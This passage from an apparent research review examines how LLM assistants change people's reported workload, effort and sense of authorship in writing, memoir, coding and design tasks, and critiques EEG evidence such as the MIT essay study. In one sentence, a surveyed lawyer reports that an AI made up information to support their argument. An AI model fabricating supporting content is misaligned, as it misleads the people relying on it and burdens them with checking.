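| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 5.3 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 | 3.39 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 | 3.94 | 8.4 |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 9.5 |

(A few people who left the page open probably inflated the time for the 3-word prompt, since times varied widely.)

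Ownership and effort rose together, with a correlation of .66. Longer prompts contained more of the plot, so the finished story was closer to what the person had typed. But effort is only part of the explanation, as the last two rows show. People found writing the longest prompts about as demanding as writing the whole story themselves, with no significant difference in mental demand, effort or time, yet they felt much less ownership of the result, whose sentences they hadn't written.

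A second experiment with 34 new people confirmed this. Ownership averaged 4.69 with prompts of at least 150 words and 4.54 with prompts of at least 200, compared with 6.19 for writing alone, so past a certain point, longer prompts did not increase ownership. Effort and mental demand did not differ meaningfully across the conditions.

The design probably exaggerated the loss in both experiments. Participants could submit only one prompt and could not edit the resulting story, so they could not make it their own by choosing and revising.

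In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) made short prompts inconvenient to submit, since a word minimum would annoy most users. Anyone who typed fewer than 150 words had to either hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, with less holding or sliding for longer prompts. Among 29 people, the median prompt grew from 15 words with a normal button to 35 with the held button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 with the normal button to 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider. Effort rose from 4 to 20 with both techniques, and mental demand rose from 4 to about 15. Frustration rose from 1 to 10 with the held button and to 6 with the slider.

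Joshi and Vogel suspect that the work participants did mattered more to their sense of ownership than the words they wrote. Ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (.50) than with prompt length (.28). One participant also felt a slightly deeper connection after moving a slider, even though this contributed nothing to the story, because "I sort of had to work for it".

The increase in ownership could have other explanations. Everyone used the normal button first, so people may have grown to like the task more before they tried the other two. Someone who cares about a story will also think harder about it and feel more attached to it, without the thinking causing the attachment. And ownership rose from a low level, in a task that people had found almost effortless. The two sets of experiments are compatible if a little work makes a generated story feel somewhat more personal,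 but only writing it makes it feel fully one's own.

### When the assistant only supplies ideas

Wu, Weber and Müller (2025), in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone*, asked 98 people to make memes by captioning well-known images. For each of three images, people spent four to five minutes thinking of captions, then picked their three favourites and placed them on the image. About half could ask a GPT-4o chatbot for help, but only while thinking of captions.

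People with the chatbot had significantly more ideas on their lists, partly because the software added the chatbot's suggestions automatically. Their overall workload was not significantly different (p = .342). Of the six subscales, only effort was lower (p = .027). Correcting for six comparisons raises that p-value to about .16.

The study was not well suited to detecting a drop in workload, because each person worked either with or without the chatbot, never both. Time was also nearly fixed, so people could use any help to write more captions instead of working less. Their workload ratings covered the whole session, including the choosing and layout they did by themselves. Fewer than half of those with the chatbot sent it more than one message. People with the chatbot seem to have produced more ideas for a similar workload, but the evidence that the ideas came more easily is weak.

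The extra ideas didn't produce better memes. A second group of people rated 150 memes of each kind and found those made with the chatbot no funnier, no more creative and no more shareable than those people made without it. On average, they rated captions by GPT-4o alone as funnier and more creative than those of both other groups, though most of that difference came from memes about work. People working without AI made most of the four funniest memes.

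These ratings measure how much strangers like a joke, not whether it suits the writer's own taste. People who had used the chatbot were less likely to agree that the captions were their own ideas, although most still did. Wu and colleagues think these people kept a sense of ownership because they always made the final choice.

A design experiment had a similar result outside writing. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students spent 30 minutes sketching a laboratory building and another 30 revising it. For the revision, half generated pictures with DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT, and half looked at real buildings on the website ArchDaily. Both groups had to draw the new version by hand.

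The researchers compared how much each group's workload changed between the first sketch and the revision:

(2.843 − 2.778) − (2.880 − 2.787) = −0.028

The first bracket is the change with AI, and the second is the change with ArchDaily. They differ by only 0.07 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.74 to a rise of 0.60, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

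The separate ratings are more informative than the overall average, which hides the changes in physical demand and frustration. Relative to the other group, physical demand fell by 0.55 standard deviations with AI, and frustration rose by 0.76, though the interval for frustration just included zero. The average was also a poor summary because the six ratings were only weakly related, with an internal consistency of .24 after the first sketch and .44 after the revision.

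Designers using ArchDaily also don't have to imagine a building from nothing, so the study shows little about how much effort image generation saves compared with working unaided. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Chandrasekera and others that came closer to that comparison. Students designing street furniture reported a significantly lower load with AI than with traditional sketching.

### Novices and experienced writers

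An assistant might save beginners the most effort, because they struggle most to start writing. But if they can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, they may have to think hard about each and end up saving the least. An assistant may take over a step that skilled writers already find easy and leave them to repair prose they dislike.

It is unclear whether AI affects novices and experienced designers differently. When Xiao and colleagues divided the students by the quality of their first sketch, novices who used AI produced better revisions than novices who used ArchDaily, while the more experienced students did about equally well with either (p = .046 for the interaction). But the judges barely agreed with one another (consistency of about .2), so it is doubtful that the split separated novices from experienced designers. The novices' advantage with AI also appeared in the quality of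 their drawings, not in their workload.

In the professional writing experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect on ownership did not differ meaningfully with people's earlier experience with assistive technology. This experience doesn't indicate how well they write, however, and all of the participants had at least an undergraduate degree. Only one of the 18 people who tried PromptCanvas was a professional writer.

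*Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a study of personal goals written by an LLM, found that people with little faith in their own abilities lost the most sense of ownership when the AI wrote for them. If the same is true of stories, the people who most want help may also end up feeling least like authors. A direct test would give beginners and published writers the same tasks with and without an assistant, and compare their workload and sense of ownership.

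### Writing from memory

An assistant can help a good deal with a memoir without knowing anything about its author. It can ask what happened next, look up when a film came out or a factory closed, and put scattered episodes in order. The author still has to remember the events, though software can show them prompts such as an old school photograph. *Eye2Recall* (2025), a paper on a reminiscence tool for older adults, notes that photographs and music often trigger memories of one's own life.

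In *RemiHaven* (2025), older people tried a system that turned their memories into illustrated life storybooks. One said they could recall the past without it, but that the book would preserve their memories for longer and let them share these with their children. This person seemed to see the system as saving the work of making a book, not the work of remembering.

*StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system for writing autobiographies that prompts people to remember before it drafts. One part of the software interviews the user while another takes notes and suggests follow-up questions. Other parts then plan and write the autobiography. The user can skip questions, edit the draft, and choose topics for the next interview. After two 15-minute interviews, the average autobiography was 1,064 words long and included about 33 memories. A simpler AI interviewer produced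 557 words and about 14 memories.

Someone who would otherwise have had to write those thousand words almost certainly did less composing, but it is unknown whether the whole experience felt easier. Talaei and colleagues asked their 28 participants about the conversation, the text, their control over it and the speed of the software, but not about workload, and nobody wrote an autobiography alone for comparison. Some participants thought the software had exaggerated the emotion in their memories, and one complained that "the tone of writing didn't feel like me". To fix these problems, they would have to rewrite sentences themselves, which is work the software was supposed to save them.

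An assistant that only asks questions leaves all the composing to the writer. Its questions might help someone who is stuck, or they might add work by giving the writer more to think about. The second story-writing experiment by Joshi and Vogel tentatively suggests that they add work. Joshi and Vogel showed 30 people questions about how to expand their prompts, such as how the relationship between the characters affected the story. With the normal submit button, median mental demand was 10 out of 100, compared with 4 in the earlier group that saw no questions, and effort was 9.5 compared with 4. Both differences were significant, though the ratings remained very low. People also had to wait for at least one question before submitting, which may have added to the burden. Of the 30 people, 24 liked the suggestions, so the extra effort was not necessarily unwelcome.

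Bui and colleagues made the most direct comparison between drafting text for writers and asking them questions. They had 401 people write about what they were grateful for, either as a private reflection or as a letter to someone. For some participants, GPT-4o completed their sentences when they paused for about a second. Someone who typed the opening of a letter to their father, for example, might see "thank you for always being there for me" appear in grey. Other participants got questions, either on request or after 20 seconds without typing, and had to write the text themselves.

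People rated the version that completed sentences as easier to use, although it sometimes interrupted them. Those who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was human work, but some overlooked the questions. Among people who got sentence completions, those who accepted more of them enjoyed the software more but felt less ownership and control. People chose how many completions to accept, so those who accepted more may have been less invested from the start.

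Ease of use is not the same as workload, and the two versions also differed in how quickly and how noticeably they offered help. Direct evidence on effort in autobiographical writing is therefore thin, resting largely on the film and album reflections in Russell and colleagues' experiment, where Copilot made no clear difference. One reason may be that researchers have focused on other outcomes. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Moon et al., 2026) cites a review by Zhang and others, which found that most evaluations of LLM reminiscence systems cover a single session and focus on how smoothly the conversation flows or how many stories people tell.

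### Relief from drudgery, or loss of the work itself

Many people want to be relieved of some of the effort of writing. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Li and others in which people wrote essays and stories with an AI assistant. They felt less ownership when the AI did most of the writing, but were willing to give up some of their pay to have its help. One woman who used StorySage said that "it wrote a better biography for me than I could do myself". Without such help, someone like her might not write a memoir at all.

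The opposing view is that composing is often the point. When Talaei and colleagues showed 20 adults an early version of StorySage, the participants said they valued the mental stimulation of memoir writing and wanted to take part in it. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026) summarises research in which keeping a journal helped people understand their experiences. Having a chatbot write the entry would be easier, but the person might not do the thinking.

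Loss of ownership can also affect people after the writing is finished. In *Optimized but Unowned*, people felt less committed to goals that an LLM had written for them, even though those goals were higher quality. People who felt more ownership of their goals were also more likely to start acting on them, though they may have been more determined to begin with. The effort saved by having an LLM write a goal is of little use if the person never acts on it.

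*AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a diary study of young professionals by Kobiella and colleagues, in which some reported more creative output and satisfaction with AI, while others felt less ownership and thought their work had become mediocre. The effect depends largely on why someone is writing. A grandmother who wants to pass her stories on to her grandchildren loses little if software writes the sentences, provided they are true, but someone writing to work out why a friendship ended needs to find the words themselves.

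The gratitude experiment partly challenges this argument. Most measures of well-being improved in every group, and positive mood rose more among people whose sentences the AI completed. They should have benefited less if the value of gratitude writing came from finding one's own words. However, they still wrote part of the text themselves, and Bui and colleagues measured the improvement immediately after a single session. The experiment also had no group that wrote without AI, so either version could have been less beneficial than writing unaided.

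## The effort of prompting, waiting and checking

An LLM assistant creates some work as well as removing it. The user has to tell it what to do, read what it produces, find the mistakes and make the result usable. People who use assistants at work readily describe this effort, but most still report a saving overall. One study of software developers' ordinary working days suggests the opposite, but its result is hard to interpret because the developers chose which tasks to do with AI.

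### One request from start to finish

Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an LLM assistant to draft a one-page report to a funder about last year's youth club.

| Step | Mental work | NASA-TLX subscales that might register it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to ask | Working out what the funder wants to know | Mental demand |
| Supplying context | Realising what the assistant doesn't know, and finding the attendance figures and guidelines | Mental demand, effort |
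| Waiting | Keeping the plan in mind, or switching to another job and back | Temporal demand or frustration if the manager is in a hurry, otherwise perhaps none |
| Reading | Following an argument that someone else has arranged | Mental demand |
| Checking | Comparing claims with the records, noticing omissions, deciding how sure to be | Mental demand, effort, and frustration if doubts remain |
| Correcting | Choosing whether to edit the draft or ask again | Effort, and frustration if the same mistake returns |
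| Fitting it in | Matching the style, figures and layout of the charity's other documents | Mental demand and effort, if the manager counts this as part of the task |

Most of the added work would raise the ratings for mental demand and effort, while not having to compose the page lowers the same two ratings. If the added work equals the saving, the manager's form will show the same ratings as if the assistant had made no difference.

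The form also reflects only the checking people actually do. A manager who sends the draft without reading it can truthfully report low mental demand, low effort and complete success.

### Metacognitive demand

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) compares using generative AI to managing a team. Managers have to know what they want, divide it into jobs they can explain, decide what to delegate, and judge the results. All of this takes metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied metacognition since the 1970s, and the paper applies the idea to generative AI. It uses the term "metacognitive demand" for a task's need for extensive monitoring and control of one's thinking.

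Metacognitive demand is one part of cognitive load. Typing a long request adds load but requires little metacognition, while working out what the request should say requires a lot. For example, someone writing an email to a senior colleague may adopt a respectful tone without thinking about it, but to get that tone from an assistant, they may first have to notice that they want it.

When a reply is poor, the user has to work out why. The request may have been vague, the assistant may be bad at this kind of task, or the same request might work on a second try. Each explanation calls for a different next step, and the user can rarely tell from the reply which one is right.

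Checking depends on how well people can assess their own judgement. Tankelevitch and colleagues distinguish calibration, which is whether people's overall confidence matches how often they are right, from resolution, which is whether they are more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose the charity manager feels 80% sure about each of ten sentences, and eight are correct. The manager is well calibrated but cannot tell which two sentences are wrong, so must check all ten.

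People may check too little. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments by Ackerman in which people settled for answers they were less sure of when a reasoning problem took longer. In other research, people judged answers more likely to be correct when they appeared sooner after the question. A long draft that appears almost at once may therefore get less checking than it needs.

These experiments did not involve LLM assistants, and Tankelevitch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with generative AI. They argue from other people's research, some of which can be interpreted in more than one way. In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and others, people kept avoiding effective ways of instructing a chatbot even after an interviewer had demonstrated them. Tankelevitch and colleagues attribute this partly to inflexible thinking and partly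 to software that gave people little feedback on their prompts. Newer models may need less careful wording, but the manager still has to tell them which of the youth club's achievements to emphasise.

### Waiting for a reply

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether waiting adds to workload. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply from GPT-4o began to appear. Each person did either three creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, or three advice tasks, such as helping someone choose between a promotion and a new job. Participants then rated the whole session on the six NASA-TLX subscales.

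Neither the delay nor the type of task significantly affected any subscale. Average mental demand ranged only from 52.4 to 56.2 out of 100, and effort from 63.9 to 67.0. Waiting would be most likely to affect temporal demand, which ranged from 25.9 to 34.9, and frustration, from 10.3 to 16.9.

About a quarter of people reported a delay when they had waited 2 seconds, compared with two-thirds at 9 seconds and four-fifths at 20. But people sent only five or six new prompts on average across the three tasks, so waiting 20 seconds instead of 2 each time added less than two minutes of waiting in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes.

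Each participant also experienced only one delay, which makes workload ratings less sensitive. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show whether using one raises or lowers workload. It also did not test waits of several minutes, when people might start another task and then have to remember where they were in the first.

People rated the replies as more thoughtful after a delay of 9 or 20 seconds (6.1 out of 7) than after 2 seconds (5.8), although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five used the time productively, for example to plan their next request. People could also check a reply less if a pause makes it seem more thoughtful, though participants' trust in the information did not differ between the delays.

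### Reading and using a suggestion

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, came closer to isolating the later steps by giving participants a ready-made suggestion instead of having them write a prompt. The 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and wrote two responses to it, one with a suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer in the analytical task and an outline with key points in the creative task.

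For the creative task, people who saw the outline rated their effort higher than those who did not (5.74 against 4.92, p = .040). An outline may add effort because it gives people something extra to consider and still leaves them to write the whole text. For the analytical task, people who saw the complete answer reported slightly less effort than those who did not, but the difference was not significant.

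The creative result is only tentative evidence, because it was the only significant difference among the 14 workload figures, including totals, that Welzel and Vincent compared. Neither total workload nor completion time differed significantly in either task.

### From doing to overseeing

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 examples of this use and said how the AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking in each one. The percentages below leave out examples where people said a kind of thinking was not relevant.

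| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking down a problem | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

People were about three times as likely to report extra effort for evaluation as for any other kind of thinking, though more than half still reported less effort.

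People's written comments help explain the extra effort. Lee and colleagues describe three shifts: from gathering information to verifying it, from solving a problem to adapting the AI's solution, and from carrying out a task to "stewardship", which means guiding the AI and answering for the result. A lawyer complained that the AI made up information to support their argument and that checking it took time. Another participant found that fitting generated code into their own "was more effort than just doing it myself in the end". But more people mentioned saving effort than doing extra work. For example, 129 said that AI had automated the creation of something, while 56 mentioned having to verify information and 48 mentioned having to keep steering the AI.

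People may have rated evaluation as less effort because they did less of it, so the lower ratings do not show that checking became easier. They reported thinking critically in only 59% of the examples. Those who were more confident that the AI could do the task were less likely to report critical thinking and reported less effort in evaluation. One sales worker said that a daily quota left little time to ponder the results. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort overall with less effort to think critically. The survey also left out anyone who had stopped using AI.

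In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) found a similar mix of savings and added work among 44 software practitioners they surveyed in nine organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Three-quarters of respondents used generative AI every day.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| AI had improved their development process | 86.4% |
| AI saved them at least four hours a week | 54.5% |
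| AI produced incorrect outputs | 54.6% |
| Too many iterations meant more review or control | 36.4% |
| Prompting was difficult and time-consuming | 34.0% |

One respondent described a cycle of reviewing, prompting again and evaluating that could take more effort than traditional development. Dasanayake and colleagues did not measure workload and say they cannot tell whether it rose or fell overall, so their survey cannot show that the relief is illusory, although the paper's title suggests it is. A practitioner who saved four hours of coding but spent one hour on prompts and reviews could truthfully report both the saving and the extra work.

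### Do developers work harder with AI, or use it for harder work?

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same developers and 445 logged tasks in more detail, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

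On the first and last days, the developers did short assigned tasks, some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and some without, and completed the NASA-TLX after each. They could use Copilot through a chat window or accept code it suggested at the cursor. Their Raw TLX scores were about a third lower when they used only the chat than when they worked without Copilot, and about 45% lower when they used only the suggestions. When they used both on one task, their scores were not significantly different from those without Copilot. Switching between the two may have added work, or developers may have switched because the first one they tried had failed.

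Developers also saved less time on tasks where they sent more prompts. Tasks with up to six chat prompts took less time than the unaided average of just under six minutes, while those with more mostly took longer. Again, harder tasks could have required both more prompts and more time.

During their ordinary work, the developers logged each task, rated its cognitive load from 1 to 7 and their productivity from 1 to 6, and noted whether they had used AI. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues reported in their 2025 paper that both ratings were higher for tasks with AI. But the analysis compared different kinds of work. About 101 of the 120 tasks with AI were development work, such as coding and debugging, compared with only about a quarter of the tasks without AI, which also included meetings, emails and lunch breaks. Developers gave development work an average cognitive load of 4.57, compared with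 3.30 for collaboration and 2.23 for everything else. This difference in tasks would produce a gap of about one point in cognitive load even if AI changed nothing.

The later analysis compared development tasks only with one another:

| Development tasks | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.14 | 0.58 (p = .008) |
| Productivity (1 to 6) | 3.93 | 3.72 | 0.22 (p = .275) |

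The difference in cognitive load is about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). On a 0-to-100 scale, it would be about 10 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 17. Productivity did not differ significantly, but that result is less certain because the paper elsewhere gives an average productivity of 4.57 for development tasks, which does not fit with averages of 3.93 and 3.72.

Using AI may not be the cause of the higher load. A developer has more reason to ask for help with an unfamiliar bug than with a typo that takes seconds to fix. If people turn to AI when a task is hard, the tasks done with AI can get higher workload ratings than those done without it, even if AI makes every task it is used for easier.

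Brandebusemeyer and colleagues consider this explanation less likely than the effort of switching between tools and checking output, because the developers had said that AI was most helpful for monotonous work. But the developers' views on where AI helps most are weak evidence of how they used it on three particular days. The researchers had also encouraged them to use AI for at least one continuous hour a day, so some may have used it where it was little help.

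Workload fell when the researchers picked the tasks, which lends some support to the idea that developers chose AI for harder work. But the assigned tasks were small and self-contained. In their real work, developers may have had to explain a large body of existing code to the assistant and then fit the new code into it, and the assigned tasks might not show that extra effort. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have developers list their upcoming tasks, rate how hard each one looks, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI.

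Another comparison suggests that using AI takes similar effort whether or not it helps. In development tasks done with AI, cognitive load was 4.70 when developers found the AI helpful and 4.88 when they did not (p = .659), while productivity was 4.00 and 3.27, respectively (p = .043). Developers found the AI unhelpful in only about 12 tasks, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference in load.

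### When checking costs more than it saves

An assistant saves time or effort on a task if

request + wait + reading + checking and correcting + fitting in < doing the task alone

Tankelevitch and colleagues compare deciding whether to use an assistant to the "attention investment" problem in programming, where people decide whether automating a job will save more attention than it requires. With an assistant, people have to decide before they know how much correction the draft will need.

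A made-up example shows how quickly the balance can change. Suppose the manager would need 40 minutes to write the charity report alone. Each attempt with the assistant takes 16 minutes: 5 to write the request, 3 to wait for and read the draft, and 8 to check it. Fitting a good draft into the charity's format takes another 6 minutes.

| Attempts needed | Total with the assistant | Saving compared with 40 minutes alone |
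|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 54 minutes | −14 minutes |

The manager could instead give up after one bad draft and write the report alone, for a total of 56 minutes. If p is the chance of a bad draft, the average time is:

16 + 40p + 6(1 − p)

This is less than 40 minutes if p is below about 53%. A more experienced manager who could write the report in 20 minutes would lose time even when the first draft was good.

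Using the assistant can also save time but increase total effort. If the manager writes alone for 40 minutes at a steady load of 50 out of 100, the accumulated workload is 40 × 50 = 2,000. Two attempts with the assistant take 38 minutes, which is two minutes less, but if hunting for mistakes raises the average load to 60, the accumulated workload rises to 38 × 60 = 2,280.

Checking takes the most effort when it means doing the task again. If the assistant adds up attendance from 30 handwritten registers, the manager can verify the total only by adding it up again or finding another record of it. By contrast, the manager can judge a title the assistant suggests for the report in seconds. Developers can run some code against tests, but they may still have to read it to find faults that the tests miss. Long drafts take a lot of effort to check if people can't tell which parts are doubtful. Omissions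 are hard to spot in any draft, as clinicians find when they review AI-drafted notes.

People can always make the inequality favour the assistant by not checking its output. A full calculation would therefore add the harm from mistakes that get through, multiplied by their probability. That harm is close to zero for a list of party games, but for a legal document it could exceed everything else in the sum. Someone else may also do the checking. One person in Lee and colleagues' survey used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns and left the verification and rewriting to another part of the team. That person's workload rating would include the time saved on writing but none of their colleagues' work.

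## Whether brain and body measures agree with reported effort

Researchers have recorded the brain activity, heartbeats, eye movements and reaction times of people using LLM assistants, and the results often don't match people's own ratings of their effort. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, workload ratings fell on three tasks, but no brain or body measure changed significantly. In an experiment on reading computer code, reaction times suggested a higher workload with AI, but ratings did not change significantly. The best-known brain study, from MIT, lists no workload questionnaire among its measures, so it can't show whether brain activity agrees with reported effort.

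### What the instruments record

| Measure | What it records | Usual sign of harder mental work | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Tiny voltages at the scalp, produced by large groups of brain cells | Stronger theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) at the front of the head and weaker alpha waves (8 to 12) further back | Blinking, muscle movement, drowsiness |
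| Near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the surface of the brain | More oxygenated blood in the prefrontal cortex | Blood flow in the scalp, head movement |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil | A wider pupil | Screen brightness, emotion |
| Heart measures | The time between heartbeats | A faster heartbeat that varies less | Physical movement, breathing, stress |

Brain and body measures record physical changes that often accompany effort but can also happen without it. A student's pupils may widen because a passage is difficult, or because the student has looked from a white page to a dark chat window.

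Many EEG studies combine the two kinds of wave into one number:

theta/alpha ratio = theta power at the front ÷ alpha power further back

According to *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), theta rises and alpha falls as a task gets more demanding, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio suggests more mental work. But the ratio can also fall from 3 to 2 because alpha rises by half while theta stays the same, which could happen if the person is getting sleepy.

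Extreme difficulty can reverse a brain signal of effort. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026), a paper on controlling underwater robots, describes "cognitive disengagement", in which a task overwhelms working memory and prefrontal activity suddenly drops. Low prefrontal activity could therefore mean that a person finds the work easy or has given up.

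The timing of a measurement also limits what it can show. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles with notices about the use of AI. The study calculated pupil size over the whole article, so it could not separate the effort of reading the notice from that of reading the news. An average over a whole session with an assistant would similarly mix prompting, waiting, reading and checking.

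### Measures that respond to difficulty but not to one another

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, found that workload ratings and measures from five kinds of sensor were largely independent of one another. If workload is one quantity, people whose ratings rise most on a hard task should also tend to show the largest changes in brain and body signals. Individual measures could meet the usual standards for assessing workload, but they did not combine into a well-defined general workload.

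An invented example shows how this can happen. Four people do an easy task and then a hard one:

| Person | Rise in workload rating | Rise in body signal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 8 |
| D | 25 | 4 |

Both measures rise for everyone, so both respond to difficulty, but the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. A person's body signal therefore doesn't help predict their rating, although a researcher who looked only at the averages would think the measures agreed.

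*Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014) reports a study of 150 people operating simulated unmanned vehicles. Several physiological measures changed with task difficulty, but a statistical search for common causes found a separate factor for each bodily system and no general factor shared by them all.

Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe experiments in which harder tasks made the heartbeat vary more, although researchers usually take less variation as a sign of high workload. They think unreliable measurement explains only part of the disagreement between ratings and brain and body measures. They also note that the two may agree better when researchers compare the same person at different times, as most experiments that collected both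 during LLM use have done.

Researchers have suggested two ways to handle disagreement between reported effort and brain and body measures. One is to choose whichever measure best predicts an important outcome, such as errors, without assuming that it captures "workload". The other is to treat ratings as people's perceptions of themselves, which may be only loosely related to brain activity, and develop separate theories for the other measures. In either case, a person's report that a task felt easier is good evidence of how it felt, but weaker evidence of how hard their brain was working.

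### The MIT essay study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used EEG to study 54 people writing essays over four months. Eighteen people used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine, and 18 worked without tools. Everyone kept the same arrangement for three sessions. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and people from the unaided group used ChatGPT. Eighteen of the 36 people in those two groups completed this session.

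Kosmyna and colleagues analysed connectivity, which measures how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically linked. Connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote unaided, weaker in search users, and weakest in ChatGPT users. They concluded that mental activity decreased as people relied more on outside tools.

ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing them. The unaided group felt the most ownership, and search users felt somewhat less.

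In the fourth session, people who had switched from ChatGPT to unaided writing showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta bands. Those who had switched to ChatGPT remembered more and showed activity in visual and prefrontal areas, much as search users had. The researchers used the term "cognitive debt" for a harm that they believe builds up as people rely on an assistant.

The researchers recorded EEG, analysed the essays, had them scored by teachers and an AI judge, and interviewed participants. They didn't collect workload ratings, so the study can't show whether the people with the weakest brain connectivity also found writing easiest.

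### Criticisms of the study

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the research but argue that its conclusions go too far. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That standard is demanding, since many researchers accept an 80% chance. A sample of 54 people could also be enough to detect a large effect. But some comparisons by essay topic used only two to four essays per group, and the fourth session split 18 people between two conditions.

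The statistical objections from Stanković and colleagues are more serious. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes. If the groups did not differ, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still be significant at the usual threshold of .05. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but Stanković and colleagues could not tell which tests the correction covered or how strict it was.

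They also object to the study's interpretation of brain connections. A connection counted as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of significant connections shows where two groups differ, but not how active either group's brains were overall. Even by this count, the groups did not rank consistently. ChatGPT users had more significant connections than unaided writers in the beta band, and stronger connectivity than search users in some bands.

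Lower connectivity could reflect less effort, but Stanković and colleagues suggest that it could also reflect shifting attention, a change of strategy or low motivation. ChatGPT users also had a different task, because they could read and select sentences that the other groups had to compose. Less or different brain activity is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show whether their ability to write has declined.

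The quoting result is easier to interpret, but reciting a sentence is a narrow test of understanding or learning. Stanković and colleagues add that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to remember. They also point out that search users quoted about as well as unaided writers (p = 1), which they think contradicts the idea that handing over more work creates more debt. This objection is only partly convincing, because search users had help finding material but presumably still wrote most of their own sentences. The problem may begin when a tool writes the sentences.

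People's reports of ownership may simply be accurate. Interviewers asked them about authorship, and those who had taken much of an essay from ChatGPT had good reason to claim less of it.

The case for "debt" depends most on the fourth session, because it was the only one that could show whether earlier use of ChatGPT affected later writing without it. But people in that session wrote on topics they had already seen, and no group returned to a familiar topic with the same tool, so familiarity could explain part of the change. The paper also contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted more accurately in that session.

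The phrase "cognitive debt" causes further confusion because it has more than one meaning. Kosmyna and colleagues apply it to individuals' mental engagement, while Storey uses it for a software team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the phrase to "technical debt", Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the future burden of releasing immature software. The word "debt" implies a problem that grows and eventually has consequences, which one switch of tools in a small group can't establish.

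The website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* acknowledges some of these points. It describes the study as preliminary, with a small sample from a few neighbouring institutions. It also states that the researchers did not separate generating ideas from writing, and did not analyse brain-wave power, which is used to calculate the theta/alpha ratio. It does not address the objections about statistical corrections or the contradictory results.

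### Experiments with ratings and other measures

Schulz and Knierim (2024), in *Cognitive Load Dynamics in Generative AI-Assistance*, made an early attempt to track load as people worked. Participants wore portable EEG equipment while building a machine learning model with either an AI assistant or ordinary web search. The assistant did not generally reduce load compared with search, and the researchers concluded that it could increase it. This was a pilot for larger studies, and because both groups had a tool, it provides little evidence about how much an assistant reduces load compared with unaided work.

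More recent experiments have included workload ratings:

| Experiment | Comparison | Workload ratings | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Copilot or no assistant, 20 people | Lower on three of four tasks | No significant change |
| Burelli and colleagues | ChatGPT or no assistant, 60 people | Tested only against performance | Lower theta/alpha ratio with AI, no significant change in heart or skin measures |
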